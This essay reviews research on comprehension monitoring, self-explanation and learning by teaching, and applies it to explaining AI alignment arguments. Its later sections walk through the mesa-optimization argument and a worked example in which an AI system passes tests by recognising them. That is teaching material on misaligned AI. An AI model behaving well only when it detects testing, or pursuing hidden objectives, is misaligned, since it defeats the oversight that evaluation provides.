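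Researchers have studied summaries more often, and found that timing matters. Griffin and colleagues describe an experiment from 2010 in which some readers summarised texts immediately and others did so after a delay. Both groups said they judged their comprehension by how much they could recall, but recall was a better guide for the readers who had waited. The likely reason is that memory of exact wording fades quickly, while a reader's grasp of the situation lasts, so a reader who can write a good summary from remembered phrases just after reading must later rebuild it from what she understood. The delay helps only if the reader then produces something, such as a summary, rather than just thinking about the text.

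*Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* cites an increase in gamma from 0.27 to 0.70 among adults who listed keywords after a delay. Most improvements are smaller. In a pool of 26 comparisons, students who only read had an average correlation of 0.14 between ratings and scores. Those who also did one of seven activities, including delayed summaries, rereading and drawing concept maps, averaged 0.41. If these were all gammas, the students would have ordered about 57 pairs in 100 correctly without the activity and 70 with it. That is an improvement, but students would still often misjudge where their gaps were.

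These results support waiting to do the blank-page version of the exercise until the source's wording has faded from memory. The experiments typically used delays of minutes, so the best delay for a long argument is unknown.

### Expecting the right kind of test

Readers also judge their own understanding more accurately when they know what understanding would involve. In their first experiment, Griffin and colleagues told some readers to expect questions about details in the texts and others to expect questions that required inferences. A third group was told nothing about the tests. Everyone took both kinds of test. Among readers who expected inference questions, self-ratings predicted inference scores better than memory scores. In the other two groups, self-ratings predicted memory scores better, which suggests that readers with no instructions treat understanding as remembering.

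The effect also appeared when the researchers gave no sample questions, and even when they described the test only after people had finished reading. The description came too late to change how people read, so it must have changed how they judged what they already had in mind.

A learner can easily use this with an alignment argument. Before she rates her understanding of mesa-optimization, she can ask whether she could both explain the argument and apply it to a new kind of system.

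The fourth experiment combined this instruction with self-explaining, in which readers explain the meaning of a text to themselves as they read. Each helped separately. But in a very similar experiment by Jaeger and Wiley in 2014, self-explaining did not improve monitoring, and the people who did it were, if anything, less likely to base their ratings on useful clues. Reading and explaining at the same time may have been too much for them. The benefit was more consistent in experiments where people explained during a second reading.

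Prior knowledge could also matter. *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* cites recent research in which self-explanation had limited benefits for readers who knew too little about the topic. This is a concern for newcomers to alignment, who often have the most gaps to find.

### Losing confidence in the wrong places

People tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. To demonstrate it, researchers ask people to rate their understanding of something like a zipper, explain step by step how it works, and then rate their understanding again. The second rating is usually lower. The drop could mean that explaining exposed gaps in their understanding of zippers, as the alignment exercise is meant to do for alignment arguments, or just that they became less confident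 in general.

In their poster *Breaking the IOED*, Zung, Tsui and colleagues reported two experiments on what happens after people's ratings of their own understanding drop. The 148 participants in the first experiment and 189 in the second rated their understanding of ten common devices from 0 to 100. Some then explained the devices, while others read expert explanations. After rating themselves again, the participants planned how they would divide 20 minutes of further study among the devices. Everyone then studied each device for two minutes in random order, rated themselves a third time and took a short-answer test.

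Explaining lowered people's ratings, and most participants planned to spend more time on devices they thought they understood less well. But the explainers' scores on the final test did not differ from the readers' in the first experiment, and the readers did better in the second, apparently because of a few devices such as the piano and the spray bottle.

The experiments suggest that losing confidence is no substitute for getting the missing information, but they don't show that discovering gaps is useless. The researchers gave everyone two minutes per device regardless of their plans, so an explainer who realised that she didn't understand pianos could not spend longer on them. The readers had also seen an expert explanation of each device before the study period began.

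*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) raises a more serious problem for using loss of confidence to locate gaps. Participants rated six items on a scale from 1 to 7, explained one, and then rated all six again. In the second and third experiments, a control group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining an item.

| Experiment by Meyers and colleagues | Average drop for the item explained | Average drop for the other items | Average drop after copying a text |
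|---|---|---|---|
| First (240 people) | 0.39 | 0.54 | no control group |
| Second (327 people) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Third (264 people) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

After trying to explain one thing, people lost at least as much confidence in their understanding of things they had not explained as in their understanding of the thing they had. The third experiment mixed devices with natural phenomena and economic questions, and someone who had tried to explain a speedometer would report knowing less about how snow forms. Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that the drop is larger for unexplained items, because the pattern varied from item to item. Some of the drop came from rating the same things twice, since even the people who copied a text lowered their ratings.

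If a person lowers all her ratings by the same amount, she may be less overconfident, but her gamma does not change and she is no better at picking out her weakest topic. A learner who struggles to explain corrigibility and then feels she understands nothing about alignment has learned little about what to read first.

This does not contradict Fukaya's results. Participants in the experiments by Meyers and colleagues each explained only one item, so they could not compare a good explanation with a bad one. A learner who explains several arguments, or several steps of one, can make that comparison. She would do best to write down the exact step where she stopped, such as why a system would object to a change in its goals, because her general feeling afterwards could be about almost anything.

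### Able learners who doubt too much

In *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a slight tendency for better learners to be worse at finding their own gaps. They pooled data on 2,406 people from 43 experiments in which participants studied items, predicted which ones they would remember and then tried to recall them. The correlation between test performance and monitoring accuracy was −0.10.

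The better learners were underconfident about particular items. They remembered more of the items they had expected to forget, which lowered their gammas. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in two further experiments, with 102 and 481 adults.

Earlier researchers had often found that good learners were also good at monitoring their own learning, but many used tests in which people recognised the right answer instead of recalling it. On such a test, a weak learner may correctly predict that she won't remember an item, then guess it correctly and appear to have misjudged herself. Because weak learners guess more, they look worse at monitoring than they are. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by including only recall tests.

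A correlation of −0.10 is small, accounting for about 1% of the differences between people. The materials were word lists, word pairs and images, and knowing whether you will remember a word is quite different from knowing whether you understand an argument. The study is a reason not to assume that talented researchers already know what they don't understand and can skip the exercise. It also suggests, more tentatively, that an able learner who says she is lost may be doing better than she thinks, and should try to finish the explanation before deciding that she is.

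### What explaining does for learning

There is much more evidence that explaining helps people learn. Researchers usually report the benefit as Hedges's $g$, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A $g$ of 0.5 means the group that explained scored, on average, half a standard deviation higher than the comparison group.

*Inducing Self-Explanation* (Bisra, Liu and colleagues, 2018) pooled 69 comparisons from 64 research reports on explaining to oneself and found an average effect size ($g$) of 0.55. If scores follow a bell curve, that would lift an average learner above about 71% of the comparison group.

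Some of the benefit of explaining may come from spending longer on the material. In a 1994 experiment by Chi and colleagues, eighth-graders who explained each line of a text about the circulatory system learned more than those who read each line twice, but they also spent almost twice as long on it. In a later experiment on mathematics problems, one group of children explained while another spent the same amount of time practising extra problems, and the two groups' results differed little.

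The type of prompt also made a difference. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) reports a $g$ of 0.87 for prompts to explain a concept and only 0.19, which was not statistically significant, for prompts to comment on one's own understanding. The British Psychological Society's account of the research gives a sensible reason for this difference, which is that people can describe how well they understand something without connecting the ideas in it. Only three studies tested such prompts, and they measured learning, not monitoring accuracy. Still, a learner who writes mostly about how confused she feels should probably return to the argument.

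Teaching someone else had a smaller average benefit. *Interactive Learning Effects of Preparing to Teach and Teaching* (Kobayashi, 2024) pooled 39 studies that compared people who studied and then taught with people who only studied. The average $g$ was 0.27, but it was 0.48 among people who knew while studying that they would have to teach and −0.02 among those who found out only afterwards.

People learned most when they prepared to teach and then taught. In 14 studies where everyone expected to teach, those who taught did better than those who only prepared ($g = 0.38$).

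Fukaya's results on monitoring were different, since expecting to explain gave no advantage. A fellow who has to explain mesa-optimization without warning may learn nothing more about it by trying, but she could still discover what she doesn't know. If she has a week to prepare, she will probably learn more, but her explanation will then show what she understands after that week and will be a poor guide to what she understood when she chose her research project.

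Preparing to teach does not help everyone. In *Learning by Teaching*, a review of the research, Fiorella (2023) reports that Fukaya found it helped only students who aimed to connect the material with what they already knew, not those who thought of explaining as summarising. In another experiment, on probability problems, students gained nothing from preparing to teach, probably because the prospect made them anxious.

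The benefits can also depend on when students take the test. In experiments by Fiorella and Mayer on the Doppler effect, students who only prepared to teach did better on an immediate test than students who prepared for an exam, but not on a later one. Students who prepared to teach and then recorded a video lecture did best on the later test. A more recent experiment, however, found a lasting benefit from preparation alone.

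### Speaking and writing

Most alignment exercises are written, but most of the encouraging experiments on explaining to an imaginary student used speech. Hoogerheide and colleagues (2016) had students learn to solve reasoning problems and then either study the material again, explain it in writing, or explain it on video. Only the students who explained on video learned more than those who studied the material again.

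Writing may still have helped, by an amount too small for the experiment to detect. Relative to studying again, the effect was 0.19 standard deviations for writing and 0.43 for video, and the difference between writing and video was not significant.

Lachner and colleagues tested writing more thoroughly, in a laboratory experiment with 147 participants and a field experiment with 50. Written explanations had no effect on learning in the laboratory. In the field experiment, participants who wrote explanations for themselves did better at applying the material to new problems, but writing for a fictitious student did not help. When the researchers combined their results with earlier ones, explaining to a fictitious student had an average effect of $g = 0.22$ on conceptual knowledge, and speaking helped more than writing.

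Kobayashi found that the advantage of preparing to teach did not depend on whether people then taught in writing. So a learner who has to explain in writing can at least get that advantage by deciding to write the explanation before she starts reading.

It is unclear why explaining aloud might work better than writing. People use "I" and "you" more often when they explain aloud, which may mean they have a stronger sense that someone is listening. In an experiment Fiorella describes, speaking helped more than writing only when the source text was complex, and the speakers gave fuller explanations. But later, having students type their explanations into a chat box to make writing feel more social did not increase learning. Writers also have to organise the text and guess what the reader knows, which takes effort they could have put into the subject.

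Writing has advantages too. Lachner and other colleagues compared the two forms in 2018 and found that written explanations were usually better organised and helped with conceptual understanding, while spoken ones contained more elaboration and helped with applying the material elsewhere. An alignment learner who wants both benefits could explain the argument aloud first and then write it down, although none of these experiments tested that order.

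All these comparisons measured how much people learned, so they don't show whether writing is worse at exposing gaps. It could well be better, because a page keeps the exact sentence where the reasoning fails. The results on writing for oneself also suggest that the blank-page exercise loses little without an imaginary newcomer.

### From science texts to disputed arguments

Most participants in these experiments were students, and most of the texts were short explanations of settled science. Tests usually followed within minutes or days. An argument about corrigibility depends on several contested premises, and a researcher may need to use it for years. Explaining such an argument might still expose gaps, but the benefit could be much larger or smaller.

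Monitoring accuracy is also hard to calculate for a disputed argument, because someone has to score the test and there is no answer key. A grader could check whether a learner has stated the premises of the mesa-optimization argument and whether her conclusion follows from them. But if she says that training is unlikely to produce systems that search for actions, experienced researchers will disagree about whether to mark her wrong, so there is no agreed score to compare with her confidence in that claim.

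The experimenters could also assume their texts were right, so they counted any departure from the text as the student's mistake. Under that scoring, a learner who got stuck on a flaw in an alignment argument would fail, and one who confidently repeated the flaw would get full marks.

The participants had usually read a text only once or twice, so they soon forgot its wording and had to rely on what they had understood. Waiting may help a learner much less if she has come across a famous alignment argument so often that she could still recite it after a month.

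## Repeating a source, rebuilding an argument, and the listener's questions

A learner who repeats an alignment argument may use nearly the same sentences as one who rebuilds it while talking. Psychologists who record students teaching each other have found ways to distinguish repeating from rebuilding, and have counted how often each happens.

### Telling and building

Roscoe and Chi, in *Understanding Tutor Learning* (2007), reviewed research on peer tutoring, in which one student teaches another. In what they call knowledge-telling, the tutor summarises what she already knows and does little elaborating or checking. In knowledge-building, she checks her understanding of the material, connects it with other things she knows, draws inferences that go beyond her source, and corrects the mistakes she finds.

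Both kinds appear in transcripts from an earlier experiment, reported in *The Influence of the Tutee in Learning by Peer Tutoring* (Roscoe and Chi, 2004). Undergraduates read a text about the human eye and then taught it. One tutor said that the iris is the coloured part of the eye and can expand or contract, which the researchers coded as a paraphrase of the text. Her listener asked whether contracting meant that the iris would get smaller. "Oh. That makes so much sense now," the tutor replied. She worked out that the pupil gets bigger as the iris gets smaller, and gave the example of someone coming out of a dark room. The researchers coded this as a new inference, because the text did not describe how the iris reacts to light.

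Suppose an alignment learner is explaining why good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that an AI system is harmless, and her listener asks why developers don't just run a thousand tests. If she answers that a harmful system would behave well in tests too, she is only repeating a premise, and the listener still doesn't know whether the number of tests matters.

If she is building, she may say that a system which recognises tests will pass all thousand for the same reason that it passed one. Then she may notice a problem with her answer. A system that occasionally mistakes a test for real use has another chance to slip up in every extra test. If it makes that mistake once in 500 times, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in a thousand tests is

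$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{500}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.86$$

So a thousand tests could be quite informative after all. She has discovered that the argument depends on how reliably the system recognises tests, which she might never have noticed if she had only repeated the standard version.

A tutor who is building can still be wrong, because Roscoe and Chi counted an answer as deep if it contained an inference or a new elaboration, and an inference can be false. Someone who invents a bad analogy for corrigibility on the spot is building in this sense. Telling can also be useful. In their review, Roscoe and Chi suggest that it may help tutors remember facts, and that a tutor may have to state the basic ideas before she can notice what is wrong with her account of them. It is fine for a learner to start by reciting the argument, as long as she doesn't stop there.

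### How much tutors tell

In studies of tutors from primary school to university, Roscoe and Chi found that most tutors mostly tell learners what to know or do, and that older tutors were not clearly better. In one study, fifth- and sixth-graders teaching mathematics demonstrated steps or told the other child what to do in 69% of their actions, and built on what the other child had said in 16%. In another, explaining concepts made up 5.7% of what middle-school tutors did.

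University students who knew their subject did much the same. When nursing and biology majors taught middle-school pupils about the circulatory system, more than half of their coded behaviour was lecturing, and only 2% of their statements were about their own understanding. Graduate students who tutored undergraduates in research methods, and high-school students who tutored younger pupils in algebra, tended to take examples straight from textbooks or exams. These examples illustrated an idea or formula and seldom required much reasoning.

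Researchers have had partial success in training tutors to do less telling. King and colleagues (1998) taught three groups of seventh-graders to explain human physiology by making connections and discussing causes. Two of the groups also learned to ask each other questions that required inferences, and one of those two learned to ask them in a set order, starting with a review of the basics. The group that asked questions in order generally scored highest on later tests, and the group that wasn't taught to ask these questions scored lowest. Even after training, all the pupils did more telling than building, and many went back to telling when the researchers took away their prompt cards.

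That relapse suggests a learner shouldn't rely on her intention to think hard. Keeping a written list of questions beside her may work better, at least while she uses it.

The evidence that building helps tutors learn is fairly consistent, but there is little of it. Roscoe and Chi searched thousands of titles and abstracts and found only six publications that recorded both what tutors did and what they learned. Tutors who built generally learned more than tutors who told. In some studies, the researchers trained certain tutors to build, which makes it more likely that building caused the difference. In others they only observed, so the difference may arise because tutors who already understand the subject find it easier to draw inferences.

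### A camera and a person

In the 2004 experiment, Roscoe and Chi compared tutors who had a listener with tutors who did not. The 24 undergraduates knew little about the eye. Seventeen of them studied the text for 30 minutes without knowing they would teach it, then took two tests. On one they defined terms, and on the other they answered short questions that required them to recall, connect or apply what they had read. In a second session, seven of them taught another student face to face, and ten made a video lesson for a student to watch later. The researchers asked everyone to go beyond the text. After half an hour of teaching, the tutors took the tests again.

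The researchers split each lesson into episodes wherever the topic changed, and sorted them by what the tutor was doing. In a summary she paraphrased the text, and in a review she returned to something she had already covered. Either kind was elaborated if she added information or inferences of her own, and basic if she didn't. In sense-making, she reasoned through something that made her curious or that she thought she had misunderstood.

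| Average number of episodes per lesson | Video lesson | Face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Basic summary | 10.5 | 13.0 |
| Elaborated summary | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Basic review | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Elaborated review | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Sense-making | 0.4 | 3.7 |

Only elaborated reviews and sense-making correlated with higher scores afterwards. Together they made up about 3% of the episodes in the video lessons and 18% in the face-to-face lessons. Elaborated summaries also contained new inferences, but they did not correlate significantly with learning. This may be because tutors often checked their own understanding during elaborated reviews and sense-making. An explainer who adds a new example to a paraphrase may learn little if she never checks whether the paraphrase is right.

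The last row matters most for the alignment exercise. According to the researchers, tutors turned to sense-making when they realised that their understanding was flawed or incomplete. Tutors with a listener did this about nine times as often as tutors with a camera, and they began 2.3 of the 3.7 episodes themselves rather than in reply to questions. Roscoe and Chi suggest that a listener's misunderstandings alerted the tutors to something wrong or unclear in what they had said. This fits the idea behind the exercise, that explaining to a newcomer exposes gaps in understanding, and suggests that a real newcomer matters.

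The face-to-face tutors also scored higher on both tests, averaging 33.0 against 21.3 on definitions and 28.0 against 20.2 on the short questions. After the researchers adjusted for the tutors' earlier scores, only the difference in definitions was statistically significant. The groups had seven and ten tutors, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in deeper understanding, and the sizes of the differences it did find are very uncertain.

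In the larger study that included this experiment, however, students who explained the text to themselves learned more than students who explained it to others, on measures of both shallow and deep learning. Students who explained it to a listener did better than those who explained it to a camera, but still learned less than those who explained it to themselves. Teaching probably takes attention away from the material, because the student has to choose what to cover and keep her listener interested. A learner new to corrigibility may therefore do best to explain it to herself until she thinks she understands it, and then explain it to someone else.

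### Questions that make an explainer think

In the same experiment, Roscoe and Chi examined all 240 questions that listeners asked about the material. They called a question shallow if the text contained everything needed to answer it. They called it deep if it required the tutor to make an inference or to judge one the listener had made.

In one exchange, a tutor first repeated the source and then rebuilt the explanation. The tutor said that people can't see anything at the blind spot because the optic nerve leaves the eye there. When the listener asked whether the blind spot was where all the nerves were, the tutor more or less repeated the explanation from the text. Then the listener asked how this affects a person's vision. The tutor reasoned that people don't see whatever the lens directs to that spot, and compared it with the place in a car mirror where a driver can't see the person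 behind. The text contained no analogies for the blind spot.

| Listener's question | Number asked | Deep answer | Shallow answer | No answer | Tutor commented on own understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 152 | 14% | 76% | 10% | 21% |
| Deep | 88 | 41% | 46% | 14% | 48% |

Deep questions were about three times as likely as shallow ones to get a deep answer, and more than twice as likely to make tutors comment on their own understanding, for instance by admitting they did not know something. In a 2008 article, *Tutor learning*, Roscoe and Chi again reported that tutors were more likely to elaborate and check their own understanding when a question contained or required an inference.

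These figures don't prove that the questions caused the better answers. All 240 came from the same seven pairs, and a tutor who was already explaining well may have prompted her listener to ask better questions. King's experiment with seventh-graders provides stronger evidence, because the researchers decided who learned to ask questions. But those pupils took turns as tutor and listener, so nobody can tell whether they gained more by asking or by answering.

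More than half of the deep questions got a shallow answer or none, so a listener who asks one good question about the argument and accepts the first reply may learn little about how well the explainer understands it. If the reply repeats a premise, the listener should ask again in a different way.

Many newcomers won't ask even once. In the graduate and high-school tutoring sessions, listeners asked about 25 questions an hour, roughly eight of them deep. The nursing and biology majors heard only about eight questions an hour in total. Roscoe and Chi say students likely ask so little because they find it hard to put their confusion into words and are embarrassed to admit it. An explainer can deal with both problems by giving the listener some questions to ask.

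King's pupils in an earlier study used unfinished questions such as "What is a new example of…?" A listener could complete questions like these for the argument about tests:

- What is an example of this that has nothing to do with computers?
- What would have to be different for a good test result to be reassuring?
- You said the system gains by passing. What exactly does it gain, and when?
- If I believed the opposite, what could you show me?

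Each of these questions makes it harder to rely on the standard wording. With the third, the listener challenges a premise that many summaries leave implicit, namely that the system cares about what happens after the test. A listener can ask it without knowing any alignment research.

It may also help if the listener tries to explain the argument back. In a study of four college tutors that Roscoe and Chi review, the tutors elaborated in response to anything resembling a question less than 2% of the time, but they followed a listener's explanation with one of their own in 27% of cases. Four tutors are far too few to establish a rule, but a listener's own version gives the explainer something definite to correct. If he says, "So it's like a burglar behaving himself in front of the police," she has to decide whether the comparison holds and where it fails.

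### Noticing a gap and leaving it there

Someone explaining a subject can notice a gap in their understanding and still be unable to repair it. One tutor in the eye experiment said that the cornea does most of the refraction, or bending of light. When his listener asked whether the cornea changes at all, he correctly inferred that it stays the same. The listener then asked how it could provide 70% of the eye's focusing power, and he replied, "I don't know. It doesn't say."

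He could probably have made some progress by thinking about glasses, whose lenses also focus light without changing shape. The eye needs a part that changes shape for a different job, adjusting between near and far objects. He had correctly found the limit of what he knew, but because the text went no further, he treated it as the limit of what anyone could work out.

Roscoe (2014), in *Self-monitoring and knowledge-building in learning by teaching*, tested whether tutors keep summarising because they fail to notice gaps in their own understanding. Sixty undergraduates studied a scientific topic, which the tutors among them then taught to a peer. Tutors did more knowledge-building if they monitored their comprehension more, knew more about the subject, or had listeners who asked questions, and those who did more of it understood the material more deeply. But many tutors checked their comprehension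 often and still mostly summarised. Their main difficulty seemed to be responding to the gaps they noticed.

Roscoe's (2008) dissertation, *Opportunities and barriers for tutor learning*, had found something similar. High-scoring and low-scoring tutors commented on their own understanding about equally often, but the high scorers were more likely to elaborate on the material as they did so. Tutors who were more interested in the subject, or more confident in their ability, also did more knowledge-building and scored higher. Roscoe did not manipulate interest or confidence, so the causes could run in either direction.

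The results matter because people usually describe the alignment exercise as a way of noticing gaps. A fellow who says "I'm confused about why the system would care about the future" has noticed one. If she doesn't try to resolve it, she may repeat it in her next three conversations, and admitting the confusion may start to feel like understanding. In the experiments on monitoring accuracy, researchers would credit her for rating her understanding of this part of the argument low, even though she still doesn't know why the system would care.

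She can avoid the tutor's mistake by attempting an answer before she looks anything up. She might say that a system could care about the future if training rewarded it for finishing long tasks, and then ask what would make that false. If she gets stuck, she should write the question down in a form someone else could answer. "Why would training produce goals that extend beyond a single task?" is a much more useful question to take to a colleague than "I'm confused about goals."

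Gaps can also go unnoticed because explainers misjudge how well their listeners understand them. Roscoe and Chi cite research in which even adult tutors often failed to diagnose what their students understood. An explainer who takes a polite nod as agreement has no reason to re-examine the step, and if the step was faulty, believing she explained it well will make her more confident in it. Asking "Does that make sense?" won't help much, because a listener can say yes without understanding. Asking him what would follow if the step were false gives her an answer she can check.

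### Teaching from memory and reading a script

Explaining an argument from memory requires at least recalling the material and putting it together in a way that makes sense to someone. Koh, Lee and Lim (2018) tried to separate these two activities in *The learning benefits of teaching*.

Jarrett (2018), in *Learning by teaching others is extremely effective*, describes the procedure. The researchers gave 124 students ten minutes to study a text on the Doppler effect, which none of them knew about, and told them that they would have to teach it without notes. Each student then spent five minutes on one of four activities:

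- teaching the material alone in front of a camera, without notes
- teaching it in front of a camera by reading out a script the researchers had written
- writing down everything they could remember from the text
- solving multiplication problems

A week later, the students returned and took a surprise test of six questions asking them to explain the main ideas in the text. *The Retrieval Practice Hypothesis in Research on Learning by Teaching* (Kobayashi, 2022) reports the differences between the groups as $d$, which, like Hedges's $g$, is measured in standard deviations.

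| Activity | Advantage over reading a script ($d$) | Advantage over arithmetic ($d$) |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching without notes | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Writing down what they remembered | 0.65 | 0.91 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an average student who taught without notes did better than about 72% of those who read from a script. But students who wrote down what they remembered, without teaching, did at least as well as those who taught without notes. The difference of 0.10 between those two groups was not statistically significant. Koh, Lee and Lim concluded that people may learn by teaching because it makes them retrieve the material from memory.

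Kobayashi, crediting Lachner and colleagues, objects that a student who reads out a script doesn't have to remember the material or compose an explanation. Because the script removed both activities, the difference between teaching and reading aloud can't show which one had helped the students.

The objection doesn't affect the comparison between teaching and plain recall, but that comparison has its own weaknesses. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had about 31 students, and the true difference could have been as much as half a standard deviation in either direction. Later results are mixed. Kobayashi lists several studies with no significant difference between explaining to others and recalling, and several in which explaining did better under certain conditions, by 0.36 to 1.10 standard deviations. The students who wrote down what they remembered may also have worked out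 connections as they wrote. According to Kobayashi, no study comparing explaining with recalling had reported by 2022 whether people who elaborated more during recall also learned more.

Kobayashi also argues that recall alone can't easily explain why speaking to an imaginary student helps more than writing to one, since recall seems to help about equally whether people speak or write. He does not consider the matter settled and proposes further experiments, including one that would compare people who teach with and without their notes. He knew of no data on how the effort of retrieval affects learning by explaining to others.

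As Jarrett notes, the experiment by Koh and colleagues had no listeners. Jarrett adds that all the students had prepared to teach, so even those who only recalled the text may have studied it differently from people preparing for an ordinary test. The result is best read as applying to people who explain things to a camera, which Roscoe and Chi found produces very little sense-making. The two experiments then fit together, because an explainer whom nobody interrupts may do little more than recall the text, and so gain about as much as she would from recall.

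Reading a script aloud is pure telling. The students who did it presumably sounded clear and well organised, since the researchers had written their words, but a week later they understood less than students who had improvised. Someone who presents the case for AI risk from detailed slides is in much the same position. A good talk is evidence that the slides are good, but the audience can't find out what the speaker understands until they ask questions.

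Having the source open can make explaining a weaker test of understanding, even when nobody reads it aloud. At least one tutor in the eye experiment looked ahead in the text to answer a question, and another stopped reasoning because the text didn't contain the answer. Without the text, they might have answered wrongly, but their wrong answers would have shown more about what they understood.

### Lay listeners and experts from other fields

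An explainer can often choose her listener. She might pick a friend with no technical background, or an economist, biologist or engineer who has never studied alignment. Both are newcomers, but they are likely to expose different gaps in her understanding.

The friend doesn't share her specialist vocabulary, so if she says "objective" or "optimise", he will ask what she means, or at least look puzzled. This helps her find words she relies on but can't explain. The listeners in the eye experiment had not read the text and knew little biology, yet 37% of their questions were deep. So a listener doesn't need expertise to ask a question that requires an inference. Often he only has to take a claim seriously and wonder what follows from it.

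But the conversation may never get past the basics. Roscoe and Chi note that tutors may have less to gain from teaching material far below their own level. Someone who spends half an hour explaining that developers train AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour by hand helps the listener, but mostly practises something she already knew. A newcomer may also accept a vivid story in place of an argument, because he has little to compare it with.

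An expert from another field is better equipped to challenge a particular step. If the explainer compares training with natural selection, a biologist knows of cases where selection did not produce what a simple account would predict. If the explainer says that a capable system will seek resources, an economist may ask why the system wouldn't trade for them. Such questions are deep in Roscoe and Chi's sense, and the explainer is unlikely to have a rehearsed answer, because the people who taught her the argument may not have been biologists or economists.

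A different risk with the expert is that he and the explainer will use the same word for different things. To an economist, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, or a decision-maker with consistent preferences. An alignment researcher may mean a program that takes actions over many steps. They can agree that advanced AI systems will be agents without realizing that they are agreeing to different claims. An expert may also be too confident in an objection that works in his own field, and an explainer impressed by his credentials may give up a sound step in the argument.

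These tutoring studies did not compare lay listeners with experts, so the choice depends on what the explainer wants to find out. If she suspects that she is hiding behind jargon, a friend is probably a good choice. If she has already explained the argument to several friends without difficulty, she has little more to learn from another one and would do better with a listener who knows the subject of her main analogy well.

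A computer program can also be the listener. Years before current chatbots, researchers had students teach river ecology to a program called Betty. Betty answered quiz questions using what the student had taught, so she failed questions on anything the student had left out or got wrong. Roscoe and Chi report that students who taught Betty and corrected her mistakes developed a more integrated understanding than students who used the same system without a teaching role.

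Betty was useful because her answers drew only on what the student had told her. But a chatbot playing a newcomer was probably trained on many versions of any well-known alignment argument. If the explainer leaves out a premise, the chatbot may fill it in without comment and reply as if she had stated it. It can still supply questions at any hour, and nobody has to feel embarrassed in front of it. To test herself, an explainer could ask it to list every step she left unstated, then try to supply the reasons herself before reading its suggestions.

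### A confident explanation meets two replies

The forum writer who found nothing deep or confusing in the case for AI risk argued that people would end up with as little say over their future as dogs or chimpanzees. The writer could usually explain this to listeners who knew some evolutionary biology or colonial history. Such listeners already have the analogies in mind and may be less likely than others to ask whether the analogies hold.

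The strength of the reply that people, unlike dogs, can understand their long-term interests depends on why dogs have so little say. If the reason is that dogs can't understand or negotiate, the comparison tells us less about people, who can do both. The comparison is much stronger if dogs have little say because they can't stop people from doing as they like. The original argument didn't include the reason, and a listener could accept it with either one in mind.

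Colonial history helps to answer this objection, since colonised peoples understood their own interests and still lost control of their future. But the colonisers were not more intelligent than the people they ruled; they had other advantages, such as weapons, ships and organisation. So the example that helps to answer the first reply also supports the second, that the argument doesn't need an AI smarter than any human.

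The writer's defence, the example of a Nobel-level AI that works for a dollar an hour, is an elaboration by Roscoe and Chi's standards and makes the argument more concrete. But it also adds the assumption that the AI works for somebody. If the AI does what its employer wants, the employer may gain a great deal of control while everyone else loses their jobs. To conclude that people in general lose their say, the writer needs a further step, such as a reason to think that the AI will pursue goals its employer did not choose, or that employers will hand over decisions they can't take back.

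None of this shows how well the writer understood the argument when first stating it. The writer may have known all the missing steps and left them out to keep the comment short, as people do on forums, or may have thought of the dollar-an-hour case only when someone objected. A reader could have checked by asking the writer to give the whole argument again without the premise that the AI is smarter than any human, and to explain why cheap labour would turn into control.

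## Explaining mesa-optimization: where the explanation breaks

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the mesa-optimization argument its name and standard form. One researcher called the paper a distillation and ranked it among the most valuable in the field, while a newcomer found its sentences dense and asked whether more could be done to communicate its ideas. Several writers have since explained the argument, including one version for twelve-year-olds and one for ten-year-olds. These explanations and readers' corrections to them show where competent people get stuck, so a learner can check whether her own explanation fails in the same places.

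### Four premises

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends only on a system's internal workings, so a bottle cap isn't an optimizer even though it reliably keeps water in a bottle. The person who designed the cap did the searching.

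With that definition, the argument goes as follows:

1. Training selects a model by how well its behaviour scores on the base objective.
2. The selected model may itself be an optimizer that searches by an objective of its own, the mesa-objective.
3. Training does not select the mesa-objective directly. It selects whatever produces high-scoring behaviour.
4. Two different objectives can favour the same behaviour in training and different behaviour afterwards.

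A model can therefore do very well in training and then competently pursue something that nobody intended.

The claim that training may produce a model that searches needs the most support. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy calculation in which they measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of options still in play. Training has $P$ bits to spend. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on building a model that does $x$ bits of searching whenever it runs, and the rest on tuning ready-made responses to $N$ different situations. The amount of optimization that reaches each situation is

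$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Each new situation leaves less tuning for the others, but the model can apply its whole search to whichever situation it is in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the budget $P$ is 10,000 and building a search of $x$ bits uses $f(x) = x^2$ of it. For $N$ situations, the best value of $x$ is then $N/2$, as long as the budget covers it. Training should therefore build a model that does one bit of searching when there are two situations and fifty bits when there are a hundred.

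This gives some reason to expect search in varied environments, but the authors say the model makes questionable assumptions, including that each situation needs a completely different policy. They also name pressures for and against search. A preference for simple models favours search, because a short program that can solve any maze takes less space than a long list of turns. A penalty on computing time favours stored responses. A system that only plays tic-tac-toe can also manage with a few rules.

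For the premise about selection, they write

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta E\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi E\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of numbers that training adjusts, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model's policy, meaning what it does in each situation. The base objective, $O_{\text{base}}$, scores only the policy, not $O_{\text{mesa}}$, so all mesa-objectives that lead to the same policy do equally well. The formula assumes that the model pursues its objective perfectly, which no real model does.

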